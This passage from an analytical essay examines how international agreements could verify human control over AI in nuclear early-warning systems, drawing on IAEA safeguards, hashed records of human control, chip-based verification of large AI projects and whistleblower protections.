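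A promise about the final decision also leaves out the software that informs it. A ballistic missile can travel between continents in about 30 minutes, so a president might have only a few minutes to decide, based on whatever the warning system reports. In 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more than five. A president who sees only "attack confirmed" doesn't have the details needed to make that kind of judgment.

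How far a leader should trust an alarm depends on how often the system is wrong. Let $a$ be the chance of a real attack on a given day and $f$ the chance of a false alarm. If the system never misses an attack and both chances are small, then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) \approx \frac{a}{a+f}$$

If $a$ is 1 in 100,000 and $f$ is 1 in 1,000, an alarm means about a 1% chance of attack. If a new model lowers $f$ to 1 in 100,000, an alarm means a 50% chance. But nobody could confirm such a low rate from experience. After ten years without a false alarm, the military could be 95% confident only that $f$ is below about 1 in 1,200. It would also have to train and test the model on simulations and test launches, because it would have no recordings of real nuclear attacks.

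The president formally decides in every one of these cases. As with UnitedHealth's length-of-stay predictions, the question is whether the model changed what the human did, but here there are no earlier decisions to compare with. The General Assembly recognised the problem in resolution 80/23, expressing concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and shorter response times.

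As with BriefCam's face search, a function could also be present but switched off. A country might keep an automatic mode for a severe crisis, and inspectors in peacetime would find a human in charge.

### How the IAEA concludes that nothing is hidden

States already let an outside body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), check that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them. Countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements must declare all their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the declarations.

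The basic method is bookkeeping. For each plant, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF) over a period:

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts}) - (\text{shipments} + \text{closing stock})$$

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 518 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg, and they must judge whether measurement error could explain the difference. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb.

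Bookkeeping alone is too imprecise for the largest plants. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so an error of 1% would be 80 kg, ten times the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and instruments that record when material moves.

All this supports conclusions only about declared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings at a site they had been visiting for years. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives it more information and wider access. A country that joins must describe its uranium mines, its nuclear research, its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and every building at its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit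 many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' for buildings at a site where they are already working. They wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories test for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see.

The country may use "managed access" to protect secrets, for example by covering a control panel, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. The IAEA then compares the inspectors' findings with satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments. If a country buys parts that only a centrifuge plant needs but has declared no such plant, it has to explain the purchase.

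The IAEA draws its "broader conclusion" if it finds no sign that declared material has gone missing and "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities" (IAEA, 2025). It then states that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". This statement is stronger than the evidence for it, because the IAEA could have missed something. The inference is reasonable only because the IAEA has searched in many ways that would probably have revealed a programme, and because it repeats the evaluation every year.

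The IAEA is also cautious about when it draws that conclusion. For 2024, it drew it for 75 of the 137 countries that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For another 61, it had not finished looking for undeclared material, so its conclusion covered only what they had declared. Morocco, whose protocol had been in force since 2011, received the broader conclusion for the first time. Some countries with very little nuclear material have an older kind of agreement that exempts them from giving an initial report on what they hold. The IAEA acknowledges that this "significantly affected" its ability to reach a credible conclusion about them.

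None of the nine nuclear-armed countries receives the broader conclusion. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements in force. In the other eight (the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan), inspectors cover only selected facilities or material. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009. So the countries whose promises about AI matter most have never accepted such a search, even for uranium.

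### What uranium has that software lacks

Iran's case shows how long the physical evidence can last. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors using the protocol's access rights took samples at three places that Iran had never declared, and the IAEA reports that they found man-made uranium particles at each. The IAEA (2025) concluded that the sites had been part of a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The particles had survived Iran's attempt to clean the sites, but inspectors found them more than 15 years after the programme ended, and they knew where to look partly because Israel had stolen Iran's nuclear archive in 2018.

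A learned model has few of the properties that make this work possible:

| | Nuclear material | A learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Material that leaves one account has to turn up in another | Anyone can copy the file, and the original stays where it was |
| Least amount that matters | About 8 kg of plutonium | A few coefficients |
| Production | Needs reactors or enrichment plants | May need only a laptop |
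| Traces | Particles can remain for decades | Overwriting the file can remove it |
| Identification | Isotopes show whether someone enriched the uranium | A fitted number can look exactly like one a person chose |

The first row matters most. Software has no equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF), because a country that hands over its only declared copy of a model may have kept ten others. Managed access is also harder. An inspector can take a swipe sample from the floor of a centrifuge hall without learning how the centrifuges work, but she can hardly trace where a number in a program came from without learning what the program does.

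### Records of human control

Gubrud and Altmann suggested asking countries to show that a person had controlled each particular attack, so that verification would not depend on inspecting secret software. Their proposal appeared in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. It concerned weapons such as armed drones, where a remotely controlled model and a fully autonomous one may differ only in their software. Even if an inspector checked the program, the owner could replace it afterwards.

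For each attack, the military would keep a record of what the operator saw and which commands she gave. It would keep the record secret but deposit a hash of it, the kind of fingerprint Nevada uses for slot machine software, with an international body. If someone later alleged that a drone had chosen its own target, the country would have to produce the record, and the body could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

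This works better than an ordinary log because the victims know that an attack took place. If the military deposited no hash for the attack, it would have to explain why. But a hash can't show that the record was true when the military made it. Software could pick the target while an operator pressed a button only so that the camera would record it. Even an accurate record shows only that the operator approved the attack, not whether she had enough time or information to refuse.

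The method is much less useful for a nuclear launch, because few people would be able to request a record afterward. Countries could instead apply it to false alarms and exercises. Each country could record what its warning software reported, what the officers did and how long they took. Because the number of alarms is also sensitive, each country could deposit one hash every day, whether or not anything had happened. If two countries later disagreed about a particular night, either could choose to reveal its record for that night alone.

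Governments are still far from adopting anything like this for drones. UN talks in November ended with a plan, weakened by Russia's opposition, to develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Checking limits on large AI projects

More recent work on verification mostly concerns the development of very powerful AI. Training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so its physical footprint is somewhat like a nuclear plant's.

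*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates several methods by how soon countries could use them. It rates counting the chips in a data centre by their unique identifiers as highly feasible within a year, and jointly monitoring everything that enters or leaves the building as highly feasible within two. The START treaty set a precedent for such monitoring by letting American inspectors watch the gates of a Soviet missile factory. This was practical because missiles are too large to hide on a person. The same is true of racks of chips, but not of a model on a memory stick.

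*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks for large-scale AI development and use. One relies on security features inside AI chips, and two rely on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, through methods such as staff interviews and whistleblowing. Using several layers helps because they are unlikely to all fail at once. If each independently missed a violation 30% of the time, all six would miss it $0.3^6$, or about 0.07%, of the time.

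A government could tamper with the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that the security of current chips would probably not withstand a determined state, and so gives data from the chips only a supplementary role. A country could also build a secret data centre with smuggled chips. To detect this, the paper proposes monitoring the black market, sometimes with officials posing as buyers or sellers, and interviewing people such as hardware vendors and the technicians who install cooling systems, since a large secret site would need many such people. These replies seem fairly good for a project with 100,000 chips.

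They fail for a small model in a warning system. Suppose the model has a million parameters and the military trains it by going through ten million simulated sensor readings ten times. Training a simple network takes roughly six operations per parameter for each example, so the total is

$$6 \times 10^6 \times 10^7 \times 10 = 6 \times 10^{14}$$

A laptop that does a trillion operations a second would finish training this model in ten minutes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, about 17 billion times as many. A country could obey a strict limit on large training runs, admit inspectors to every data centre, and still have this model in its early-warning system. The three layers that depend on chips don't help here, so verification would have to rely on people.

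### What insiders can add

A whistleblower can know things that no scan would reveal, such as who ran the training script or whether officers always accept the software's assessment. Her evidence is strongest when it includes documents that others can check. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside it that let experts judge what Israel was making. A claim without documents is weaker, partly because a rival government could have planted it, so inspectors should treat it as a reason to investigate.

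A lack of whistleblowers is stronger evidence of compliance when more people would know about a violation. Suppose each of them has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that all stay silent is under 1% if 500 people know ($0.99^{500}$), but about 90% if only ten do. Building a data centre takes hundreds of people, but a small team could add a model to a warning system, and many of its users might mistake it for ordinary software.

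Whether insiders speak also depends on what they expect to happen to them. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu, and he spent 18 years in prison, whereas the whistleblower in Illumina's case received a large reward. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* replies to such doubts that governments would probably sign an agreement only if fear of AI were already widespread, in which case some insiders would share it. That is plausible for researchers at an AI company but less convincing for missile officers, whom the military selects partly for their willingness to keep secrets.

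*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that employees visit a place controlled by the foreign inspectors, because a government might block or alter a whistleblower's messages. Every employee would go for the same length of time, since whistleblowers would be easy to identify if they stayed longer or if only some employees went. The paper says this may be impractical for the largest companies, which have around 100,000 employees. An employee may not know what her government has declared, and so may not realise that what she sees at work contradicts it, so the inspectors could ask her to check the relevant part of the declaration.

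A nuclear power is unlikely to let its launch officers talk to a rival's inspectors. It could still protect officers who report forbidden systems to its own parliament or to an independent inspector with the right clearance. Other countries would learn little directly from these reports, but a general who wanted to install a forbidden system would have to worry about being reported at home.

### What nuclear powers could show each other

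A country could more easily show that a launch requires a human action than that no machine learning model is involved. If a missile can't launch until two officers turn keys that close an electrical circuit, inspectors could examine a sample of the switches and wiring without reading any code. Provided the switches have no bypass, this would be good evidence that software can't launch those missiles by itself, but it wouldn't show why the officers received the order.

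For the warning software, the nearest precedent is a device for inspecting warheads. Between 1996 and 2002, the US, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure an object in a closed container and show only whether it had agreed properties, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium. A similar device could scan a country's warning software for neural networks and show only a green or red light. Both sides would have to trust the device, which was already difficult for warheads. Someone would also have to confirm that the scanned files were the ones in use. A green light would not rule out a small formula fitted to data.

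In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They could start by using it to exchange the written policies that resolution 80/23 asks for, including the steps a person must carry out between a sensor reading and a launch order. Outsiders still couldn't verify that either state followed its policies, but an officer who saw her own side break one would recognize the violation.
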